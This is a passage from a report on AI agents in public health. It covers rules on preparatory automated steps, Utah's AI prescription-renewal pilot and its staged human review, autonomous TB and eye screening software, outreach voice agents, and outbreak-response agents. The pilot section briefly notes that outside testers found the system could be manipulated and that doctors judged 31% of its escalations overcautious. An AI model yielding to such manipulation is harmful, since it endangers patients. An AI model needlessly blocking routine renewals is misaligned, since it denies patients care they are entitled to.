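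The laws treat these earlier steps differently. Germany's section 35a applies to the formal administrative decision, so an agency can automate the preparation as long as an official makes that decision. Canada's directive covers systems that assist with decisions, so it would probably cover the labelling of the letter. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. An agent that only sorts incoming post might qualify, but one that assesses whether someone's health has improved would not.

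The SCHUFA judgment offers the most useful principle because it focuses on the step that settles the outcome rather than on the formal decision. To test for such steps, an agency could copy 50 old case files in which the agent correctly recorded a missing form, change the label in the copies to "form received", and have officials review them without knowing which label is original. If the officials continue the payment in 48 of the 50 cases, they are relying on the label instead of checking the post log. The label is then in effect the decision, and the agency should give it the same safeguards as a decision.

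Some harmful steps never lead to a decision, as when the county's screening agent leaves a man off its list. A court might accept that missing a cancer test affects him significantly, but someone would first have to notice the omission. The same problem arises with benefits when an agent doesn't tell a claimant about an extra payment she could apply for.

Scale causes a similar difficulty because Article 22 considers each decision separately. An unnecessary reminder letter is too trivial to count as a significant decision, even if 10,000 are sent. The AI Act and Canada's directive handle scale better because they assess the whole system, including its effects on groups. They are less useful to an individual who wants a particular mistake corrected, so a claimant needs both kinds of rule.

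An agency can make the law easier to apply by deciding in advance which steps count as decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends workflows with clearly defined decision points and approvals, mainly to stop one error from causing others. In the disability case, the agency could designate three decision points: concluding that a form is missing, concluding that someone's health has improved, and stopping the payment. At each, the agent would record its evidence and an official would check the original document. The woman would receive a notice after either of the first two, while she still had time to resend the form or ask her doctor for a clearer letter.

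## What happened when Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions?

In October 2025, the US state of Utah signed a 12-month contract that allows an AI system to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The system, made by Doctronic, a health technology company founded in 2023, launched publicly in January 2026. Seven months later, doctors were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The published results therefore show how often doctors agreed with the AI, but not what happens when nobody checks its decisions first.

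The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed despite its title. The Office can temporarily suspend state rules to test a product if the regulator for that field agrees. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for authorising renewals, which normally requires a licensed professional.

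In its proposal, attached to the contract, Doctronic argues that renewals take up doctors' time and that patients get sicker when they run out of medicine. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including its cost.

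### From the request to the pharmacy

The contract describes these steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. If it can't, the request ends there.
3. Doctronic searches Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.
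4. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The system applies clinical guidelines. It then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The second and third steps rely on evidence from outside the conversation, but the fourth depends largely on what the patient knows and chooses to say. A patient can't report a decline in kidney function that has caused no symptoms, and Surescripts may still list a drug that a hospital doctor told the patient to stop taking.

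Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients pay $4 per renewal (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). Pavelle told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

The system can renew only drugs on an approved list, which originally had 192 entries, including vitamin D, antidepressants, contraceptives and drugs that prevent blood clots. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances (drugs under special legal restrictions, usually because people may misuse them). After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. These limits on the system's agency stay in place throughout the pilot, while its autonomy increases in three phases.

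### Three phases of review

| Phase in the original contract | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before anything goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone else | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a separate quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Phase one keeps a human in the loop, with a doctor reading every case before the prescription is renewed. In phase two a doctor still reads every case, but only after the renewal, when the patient may already have taken the pills. The contract sets no deadline for this review, although the state has since said that it must happen soon after the renewal. A few days' delay would rarely matter for a cholesterol drug, but it could be dangerous if the AI had missed signs of bleeding in someone taking a blood thinner.

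Two press accounts of the phases differ, and the original contract supports neither. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the AI would act alone. Fierce Healthcare described phase two as a check of 10% of cases.

The state later amended the contract. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. The 250-prescription threshold matches the one Becker's reported, but phase two still involves later review by a doctor.

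The amendment is an improvement. Under the original rule, 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would have averaged little more than one per drug, so some kinds of medicine could have moved to phase two with hardly any reviewed renewals. If the new groups are the nine classes on the contract's drug list, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before all nine move to phase two. But a group can still include drugs with very different risks. The anti-clotting class has five drugs, including aspirin and the much riskier apixaban and rivaroxaban, so 250 safe renewals that were mostly for aspirin would provide little evidence about the other drugs.

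The original contract also doesn't specify what results would be good enough. It lists what Doctronic must measure in phase one, such as the share of requests the AI approves and how often doctors agree with it. Later pilots have numerical targets. Legion Health, which runs another renewal pilot, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

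### The first five months

Before the launch, the main evidence was Doctronic's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study is weak evidence about renewing long-term medicines. In May 2026, the state published the first results from the pilot, which covered five months.

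The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. At least one of the two doctors supported 97% of the recommended renewals. Reviewers considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

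For every 100 requests, the first doctor agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommended renewals and 19 of the 28 escalations, or about 85 decisions in total. About nine patients in 100 were sent to a doctor unnecessarily, and about two got a recommendation that neither doctor would approve without more information.

The 97% figure overstates the agreement because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the approval rate. If second doctors had reviewed all the recommendations and also questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have questioned 3% and each alone would have questioned another 6%, leaving only 85% approved by both.

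Some disagreement is normal, since doctors differ in how cautious they are. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a reasonable standard for judgement calls, but it can't show whether the AI and the doctors missed the same problems. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals on information the AI had gathered. Automation bias could also have affected their judgements.

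Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, although Fierce describes the sample as small. If there were 100 requests, and so 72 recommended renewals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 82% to 96% (a 95% confidence interval). With 1,000 requests, the range would be 89% to 93%. Even the top of the wider range is below Legion's 98% target, though the two pilots may count agreement differently.

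About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the system's disagreements with doctors from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of the work of measuring them for later phases.

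Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state said it would welcome a less overcautious system in the long term but was not rushing. Tuning could spare patients unnecessary appointments, but it would make the earlier reviews weaker evidence about the new version. The contract does not require the count of reviewed patients to restart when the software changes.

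### What 250 safe renewals can prove

Suppose phase one ends with no serious errors in 250 patients. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 250 patients, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so the true rate could still be as high as about one renewal in 83, at 95% confidence. With no serious errors in 1,000 patients, the upper limit would be about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives a quick approximation of this limit.

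These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower. But Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients in Utah could use the system in its first year. In 20,000 renewals, a 1.2% error rate would mean 240 serious errors, and a 0.3% rate would mean 60.

The calculation also generously assumes that each patient is an independent case and that later patients, drugs and software will resemble the early ones. People who volunteer for an AI renewal may be healthier or more confident than those who come later, and the Office acknowledges in its memorandum that nobody knows how the pilot's users differ from other patients.

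The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, the upper limits rise to about 2% after 250 patients and 0.5% after 1,000. Catching more errors would therefore reduce both the uncertainty and the harm to patients.

A rate of 0.3% might still be better than what patients get now. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, according to the memorandum, and some of those decisions must also be wrong. The contract doesn't require a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so the pilot can show how often doctors agree with the AI but not whether the AI is safer than they are.

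Phase three relies on samples, which can easily miss rare errors. If 0.5% of renewals are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains no errors is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. The table applies the same calculation to programmes of different sizes, again assuming that reviewers recognise every error they see.

| Renewals per month | Average number that are wrong | Chance that a 5% sample misses them all | Chance that a 10% sample misses them all |
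|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 78% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 25 | 29% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 8% | Under 1% |

The chance of finding an error depends on how many renewals doctors review, rather than what percentage. If 1 in 200 renewals is wrong, doctors would need to review about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At 50 reviews a month, that would take a year, during which about 60 of 12,000 patients would have received a wrong renewal. A small programme therefore needs to review a larger share of its renewals than a big one, so the contract could set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

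Small samples are better at detecting a sudden failure. If a software update pushed the error rate up to 5%, a sample of 50 would contain at least one error about 92% of the time. Doctronic could also keep reviewing every blood-thinner renewal and only a small sample of vitamin renewals, since a random sample of all renewals would consist mostly of whatever patients request most.

### The request to suspend the pilot

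On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, although the contract called for sharing performance results with the state medical board. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and to consider whether the dose is still right. Without this review, they warned, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

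The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It described the Board's role as advisory and suggested that the Board had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing its letter outside a public meeting. But it invited the Board to review the pilot's data and future proposals, and the state and the Board later set up a joint working group.

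The state's main argument was reasonable for phase one, when a doctor could still stop a bad renewal. It did not address the Board's concern about later phases, in which the AI would make the assessment and a doctor might never see it.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, focused on those phases in a June letter to the Board. It argued that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that a system is safe to use alone, and that an evaluation should also look for missed problems, wrong refusals and worse results for underserved groups. The College urged the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was independent evidence that they were safe, effective and fair.

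That is a demanding standard, and no study of doctor-approved renewals could fully meet it. Phase two could help, because doctors would still review every renewal after the AI had acted. The evidence would be stronger if doctors outside Doctronic did those reviews without seeing the AI's decision, and if someone tracked what happened to the patients.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello had already criticised the limited evidence and the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. She also noted that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. Someone who renews a blood pressure drug online may miss an offer of cancer screening. The contract's limit on repeated renewals reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

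Mello thought the pilot might be a promising way to improve access to medicines, given proper oversight and accountability. The state has since started an independent evaluation, and its slides list her as a member of its health-care AI advisory group.

### Medical records and the drug list

Critics also objected that the AI could renew a prescription without seeing the patient's full medical record. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Office concedes much of this objection. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, while a medical record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a note that a doctor stopped the drug. The Office adds that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

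The Office nevertheless decided not to require access to the record. It argued that telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without a patient's earlier records, and that Utah pharmacists can already provide an emergency refill using the pharmacy's own file. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring the record could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

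As a compromise, the Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their record or book a free video appointment with a clinician. Patients could decline both and still use the service, but Doctronic would record their reasons. This would help the state learn why people don't share their records, but it gives no extra protection to those who decline. The comparison with emergency refills also favors the AI too much, because emergency refills generally cover a short gap until a patient can reach their doctor, and the memorandum itself notes that a local pharmacist may know the patient.

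The memorandum justifies this compromise largely by the drug list, which it says excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included certain blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The memorandum itself proposes requiring up-to-date laboratory results before the AI renews those blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone. The case for making records optional is therefore weaker for these drugs than the memorandum suggests.

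Other proposals were more convincing. For the blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and would send the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at around day 90. The AI could not renew short courses of steroids.

The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. Its slides for the Board also mention better access to records and a "clarification of process on certain drugs". The Office's list of contract changes includes both removals and the new rule for phase two. It does not include the extra checks for blood thinners and steroids, so it is unclear whether all of those checks are in force.

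### Who is liable for a bad renewal

The contract suspends certain licensing rules but leaves patients' right to sue intact. Doctronic tried to limit that right in its terms of service, claiming that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap would almost always be $200.

In its memorandum, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals because, in its view, Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The slides list clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot. The original contract did not require malpractice insurance, although Doctronic says it has a policy that covers the AI. The Office now says that companies in its prescribing pilots must either insure against the AI's mistakes or set aside their own money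 to cover them.

The position of the doctor named on the prescription is less clear. In phase one, that doctor can read the case and refuse the renewal, but in phase three most renewals would carry the name of a doctor who had never seen them. The contract protects doctors from state discipline if their only involvement is being the named prescriber. But the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that protection.

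Patients could still sue the doctor or the company, but it isn't clear who would be liable. In *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello told Marketplace that courts had not decided whether the company behind an AI is as responsible as a prescribing doctor, mainly because nobody had asked them to. It would be fairer to hold Doctronic primarily responsible for renewals that no doctor reviewed, since the company controls the system and the named doctor had no chance to stop an error.

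### After the first year

The contract's 12-month term ended in late October 2026. The original text allows one extension of up to a year, while the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions up to two. According to that page on 24 October, the Office had yet to decide whether the Doctronic pilot would continue. The page did not report any group of medicines reaching phase two or any results from the independent evaluation.

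Utah has meanwhile approved three more pilots, which it announced on 5 October. One is another renewal service, from August AI, but the other two go further. Nolla Health's system can diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe creams for it, and Expect Fitness's system can plan physical therapy for pelvic floor problems. The state also signed agreements with two large health systems to test AI tools, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

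The rules for these treatment pilots are stricter than Doctronic's original contract. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To move to the next stage, a company needs at least 95% agreement with doctors over hundreds of cases, and its AI must not miss any condition that should have made it stop. A severe adverse event returns the system to full review by doctors. New proposals also go to outside evaluators and to a working group of the Medical Licensing Board, whose members had complained of being left out the first time.

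Even so, Utah let AI systems start new treatments before it had published any results from renewals that no doctor approved in advance. If the state did not extend Doctronic's contract, the company had to give it a final report by late November covering any injuries, complaints and lawsuits.

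## How far do agents act in screening, outreach and outbreak response?

Some screening software already reads a medical image and gives a result that no clinician has to confirm, which is less human review than Utah's renewal system had as of mid-2026. Outreach systems can hold a whole conversation with a patient, but there is little evidence on whether this gets more people screened. In outbreak response, most agents are prototypes that gather information and draft documents for people to act on.

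### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when health workers screen people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, but WHO (2025) has kept it. The software has a lot of autonomy, but it isn't an agent because it only scores individual images.

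Staff take the X-ray, and the software scores how likely it is to show TB. The screening programme chooses a threshold in advance. People whose X-rays score above it have a confirmatory test, usually on a sputum sample, before any treatment starts. Those whose X-rays score below it may go home without anyone reading the image.

WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes how its experts compared three software products with human readers on X-rays the developers had no access to. Evaluators set each product's threshold so that it detected 90% of TB cases, then measured how many people without TB it correctly cleared. Results varied between places for both software and human readers, and the ranges overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference between them.

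Human readers also disagree. EMJ's *CAD Chest X-Ray for Tuberculosis Diagnosis* reports a comparison on 498 X-rays from patients with symptoms, in which one radiologist flagged 50 as TB, another flagged 99, and the software flagged 81. The software and the second radiologist each caught 76.5% of the confirmed cases. The first radiologist caught 64.7% but raised fewer false alarms. In many places, the alternative to the software is a general practitioner with no radiology training, or no reader.

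In June 2025, WHO approved six software products for detecting TB, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still doesn't recommend the software for children under 15.

Results from community screening are weaker. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) tested one product in South Africa on 501 people with TB and 938 without it. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cases, the software correctly cleared 44.9% of the people without TB, far below WHO's target of more than 70%. It was also less accurate for people with HIV and for people without symptoms.

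To detect 90% of cases, the researchers had to lower the threshold from the developer's setting of 50 out of 100 to 5. Even a threshold of 10 missed 15% of cases, so a programme that kept the developer's setting would have missed at least that many.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 200 of whom have TB. The table uses the accuracy Scott and colleagues measured at the two lower thresholds.

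| Threshold | TB cases sent for testing | TB cases missed | People without TB sent for testing | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 20 | 5,400 | 5,580 |
| 10 | 170 | 30 | 4,498 | 4,668 |

The higher threshold saves about 900 tests but misses ten more people with TB. Whether that is a good trade depends on the programme's budget and what else the money could do, so software can't settle it. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) also treats the threshold as a decision for the programme. People still make the most important choice, but they make it once for everyone rather than for each X-ray.

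Scott and colleagues also compared costs. Giving the sputum test only to people flagged by the software cost $2,207 to $3,745 for each case found and treated, against $4,698 for testing everyone. But testing only flagged people found fewer of the cases, with a diagnostic yield of 40% to 59% instead of 65%. A programme with a fixed budget might still find more cases overall this way, because it could screen more people.

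### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina before a person notices any change in their sight. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, as the first system to give a screening result for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months.

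The trial behind the FDA's decision enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The system detected about 87% of patients with more than mild diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. The authorisation covers adults aged 22 and over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. The FDA has since authorised at least two competing systems, so this kind of autonomous screening is an established product in the United States.

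### Why these tools can work alone

A person the TB software wrongly flags has to give a sputum sample, and a person the eye software wrongly flags has to visit a specialist. Both are inconvenient, but the next test corrects the mistake before treatment starts. Because that test uses new evidence, it is a much better check than a second look at the same X-ray.

The narrow task also makes the software easier to test. Evaluators can run it on thousands of old images with known results and measure its errors before any patient depends on it. An agent that chooses its own steps is much harder to test this way. If the software fails badly, the damage is limited to wrong scores, because it can't write to a patient's record or cancel an appointment.

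A confirmatory test doesn't protect people the software wrongly clears. In the TB example, 4,420 people score below the lower threshold, and 20 of them have the disease. The programme could give the sputum test to a random sample of the 4,420, but it would have to test about 660 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. Someone whose eye disease is missed has another chance of detection a year later if they come back, but someone with missed TB may infect their family in the meantime. However, Scott and colleagues found that the software caught almost everyone who was probably infectious.

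The narrow task is also a limitation, because the TB products that WHO reviewed couldn't detect other lung diseases. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a tumour that a radiologist might have noticed. This matters most for people who came to a clinic because they were already coughing. WHO expects such patients to have further investigation after a low TB score, so a clinic that sends them home without it is relying on the software to rule out diseases it can't detect.

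### Phone calls about bowel cancer screening

The best-known study of an outreach agent is *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities in Colorectal Cancer* (Bhimani, Baker and colleagues, 2025). For about a week in September 2024, a voice agent named Ana phoned 1,878 patients of WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland. All were due for bowel cancer screening and had no active online account. Ana explained the screening in English or Spanish, answered questions and offered to arrange a home stool test, without a staff member on the line.

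Among Spanish speakers, 18.2% agreed to receive a test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. Part of the gap arose because calls connected with 69.6% of Spanish speakers but only 53.0% of English speakers. Among the people Ana reached, about 26% of Spanish speakers and 13% of English speakers agreed.

This is an encouraging sign that such agents can work in languages other than English. But the agent called both groups, so the study can't show whether it did better than a human caller, a letter or no contact. Spanish speakers may have been more receptive for reasons unrelated to the agent, for instance if they had rarely received calls in Spanish about screening. Bhimani and colleagues, some of whom work for Ana's maker, Hippocratic AI, acknowledge that cultural and social factors could have contributed.

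Other researchers have overstated the result. Basu, Bermudez-Canete and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing AI solutions for population health in primary care*, cite the study as showing more engagement than "conventional teams" achieved, but the study included no such teams. A health department that relied on this summary might replace its callers without evidence from the study to support the change.

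The study also didn't track whether anyone completed the test. In the Azores, where residents must agree before they receive a kit, about one in five of those who agree never return it. At that rate, the 191 WellSpan patients who accepted would have completed about 153 tests. Goiana-da-Silva, Tude-Graça and colleagues (2026) report the Azores figures in *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing*. They argue for using voice agents there, but note that no study they cite has tested a voice agent of this type on responses to invitations or on returned kits.

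Simpler automation has better evidence. EMJ's *Text Messages Boost Colon Cancer Screening Uptake* reports a randomised trial of 1,275 adults at eight health centres in New York, in which automated texts led more people to complete a stool test than nurses' phone calls did. The comparison was a little uneven because the nurses made only one reminder call, on day 8, according to the abstract on cancer.fr, while the other group got three texts. The texts were written in advance, so staff could check all the wording before any were sent.

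Texts seem to work best for people who have already agreed to a test. In a Catalan trial described by Goiana-da-Silva and colleagues, reminders raised the share of kits returned from 53.7% to 64.2% among people who had requested one. In a second trial, researchers sent texts instead of letters to people who had not responded to earlier invitations, but stopped early because participation did not improve. A voice agent might be more useful for this second group, who may have questions or fears that a text can't address. A department could test this by randomly assigning them to the agent, a human caller or a letter, and comparing how many kits each group returns.

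Software can also help staff decide whom to contact first. HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Outreach System Improves Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a programme at the US health system Geisinger that used machine learning to guide outreach to patients overdue for screening. Researchers linked the programme to more completed screening and lower mortality. This supports using machine learning to prioritise patients, but it isn't evidence that an agent should call them.

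A screening call can also become riskier as it goes on. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, rate scheduling as low risk, preventive outreach as moderate and medical advice as high. Suppose a patient tells Ana that he has noticed blood in his stool. He needs to see a doctor, and posting him a screening kit could delay that or falsely reassure him. A single risk rating for the whole call is therefore not enough. Adams and colleagues want urgent or uncertain cases to go automatically to a clinician, but this works only if the agent recognises them.

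### A chatbot for hereditary cancer risk

*Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* (Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a much stronger study. Software searched the records of two US health systems for patients whose family history suggested a hereditary risk of cancer. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,554 of these patients to be invited to learn about genetic testing from a chatbot, and 1,519 to be invited to learn about it in an appointment with a genetic counsellor.

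| Outcome | Chatbot | Counsellor | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the chat or appointment | 25.7% | 23.8% | 2.0 (−1.1 to 5.0) |
| Ordered a genetic test | 15.0% | 18.1% | −3.1 (−5.7 to −0.5) |
| Completed a genetic test | 12.3% | 13.6% | −1.3 (−3.7 to 1.1) |

The researchers decided in advance to treat the two methods as equivalent if they differed by less than 11 points on the first outcome and 5 points on the last. Both results met that standard, but the confidence interval for completed tests includes a drop of 3.7 points, which would be more than a quarter of the tests in the counsellor group. At one of the two health systems, the trial didn't establish equivalence for completed tests.

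Only about half the trial's patients were in the chatbot group, and 400 of those finished the chat, although Basu and colleagues present the trial as evidence about AI agents guiding more than 3,000 patients. The chatbot also had far less freedom than Ana. A team of specialists wrote its information and its answers to likely questions, and any question without a prepared answer went by email to the genetic counselling team.

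Staff did much of the remaining work in both groups. Assistants confirmed that patients were eligible, sent the invitations, phoned people who didn't respond and entered the test orders. In the chatbot group, they also contacted patients to confirm that they wanted the test. Of the 5,302 patients randomly selected from the software's list, only 3,073 were eligible for the trial. Its criteria were stricter than a clinic's would be, but this list, like the one in Alabama, needed checking.

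The design can show that a scripted chatbot gets about as many patients through this process as counsellors do, at least when most of the patients speak English and live in cities. It leaves open how an agent that composes its own answers would do, and whether a department could safely remove the assistants.

### Agents in outbreak response

Public health staff already use software that scans news reports and health data for signs of an outbreak. Agents that also interpret the signs and recommend a response are at a much earlier stage. *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives guidance on "deep research" tools, which search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. The guidance draws on an internal evaluation from 2025.

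Three other systems are experimental. Wattamwar and Akwafuo (*ARIES*, 2026) built a team of agents that answers questions about outbreaks, and Mao, Xu and colleagues (*EpiPlanAgent*, 2025) built one that drafts response plans. Yang, Shan and colleagues (*AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, 2026) propose a system that would cover every step from the first signal to a recommended response.

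| System | What it does alone | What a person does | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research tools | Search public sources and write a report | Defines the task, checks the report and answers for it | Commercial products |
| ARIES | Queries WHO outbreak notices, CDC statistics and research papers, then combines the findings | Asks the question and checks the sources | Prototype |
| EpiPlanAgent | Turns a case report into a list of tasks with deadlines and responsible bodies | Supplies the report and gives feedback on the list | Prototype, tested on scenarios |
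| The system proposed by Yang and colleagues | Monitors data, estimates risk, drafts alerts and ranks possible responses | Verifies alerts and decides on the response | Concept |

CDC recommends deep research tools for tasks such as comparing state policies or summarising news about an outbreak, provided a qualified expert checks the result. It advises against using them to process personal data, calculate infection rates, model outbreaks, or make legal or clinical judgements. Yet one of its sample prompts has the tool decide whether CDC may legally accept the terms of an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the advice against legal judgements.

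The guidance also excludes work with a deadline too tight for an expert to check the output. This rules out much of the work on the first day of an outbreak, when officials most want quick answers. The rule is sensible for a general tool that searches the web, because a false claim about a new disease could spread through several agencies before anyone traced its source.

The evidence for ARIES is thin. Wattamwar and Akwafuo asked it one question, about the spread of a type of mpox, and compared versions of the system by the length of the report and the number of sources. One version wrote 323 words from 3 sources and another wrote 2,962 words from 20. They did not check whether either report was correct, and they did not test their conclusion that ARIES surpasses people in speed and verification.

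Mao and colleagues tested EpiPlanAgent in a small trial, for which they recruited 25 public health professionals and wrote 16 scenarios covering eight diseases. Three experts scored each plan by the share of required actions it included. Plans written by hand scored 68.7% and took 24.5 minutes on average. Plans made with the system scored 78.0% at first and 82.4% after a round of simulated expert feedback, and took under two minutes.

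The system's speed is impressive, but the scoring favoured it. The system retrieves its actions from a database of official guidelines, and the experts' checklist also came from national guidelines. Plans lost no points for unnecessary or harmful actions. Even the better plans left out more than a sixth of the required actions, and an official might not notice because the rest of the plan looks complete. The database also covers only the eight diseases, so the system would be least useful for a new disease.

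### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose a county health department runs an agent that monitors social media, pharmacy sales and local news. The agent reports a possible outbreak of severe respiratory illness. People are posting about bad coughs, sales of cough medicine have doubled, and a news site has reported "a mystery virus". The three signals seem to support each other.

The alert is false. A pharmacy chain has cut the price of cough medicine. The news site based its story on a bulletin the agent itself issued last week, and many of the posts are reactions to that story. Yang and colleagues warn about this problem, which they call circular reporting, and recommend tracking where each signal came from.

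If an agent sends a false outbreak alert only to the on-call epidemiologist, she phones two hospitals, asks the laboratory for its recent results and closes the case by morning. If the agent can also message every clinic, doctors may isolate patients and order tests unnecessarily. If it can warn the public or close schools, parents miss work, worried people crowd the emergency department, and fewer people may believe the next warning.

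Acting on an alert is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the outbreak is real, *H* is the harm the action would then prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting. The figures below are invented.

| Action | Cost | Harm prevented if the outbreak is real | Worthwhile if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate overnight | $2,000 | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Close schools for a week | $2 million | $5 million | 40% |

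If one alert in 20 is real, investigating all 20 costs $40,000 and prevents $1 million of harm. Closing schools after all 20 would cost $40 million to prevent $5 million of harm. A health department should therefore tolerate many false alarms as long as an alert leads only to an investigation.

A missed or late alert can easily do more harm than all the false alerts. Yang and colleagues cite a study from the Chinese city of Weifang in which machine learning gave warnings about five days earlier than conventional thresholds. If cases double every four days, 20 cases grow to about 48 in five days. The department then has more than twice as many patients to treat and contacts to trace, and the disease may have reached another county.

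The calculation assumes that staff investigate the twentieth alert as carefully as the first. With 20 alerts a year they probably would, but with 20 a day they would soon start to ignore them. Yang and colleagues call this alert fatigue and suggest running an agent in shadow mode first. The department could then count how many alerts were real and how much earlier they came than routine reports. Testing the agent on past outbreaks is less reliable, because a language model may have learned during training how those outbreaks ended.

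### Who should issue warnings and restrictions

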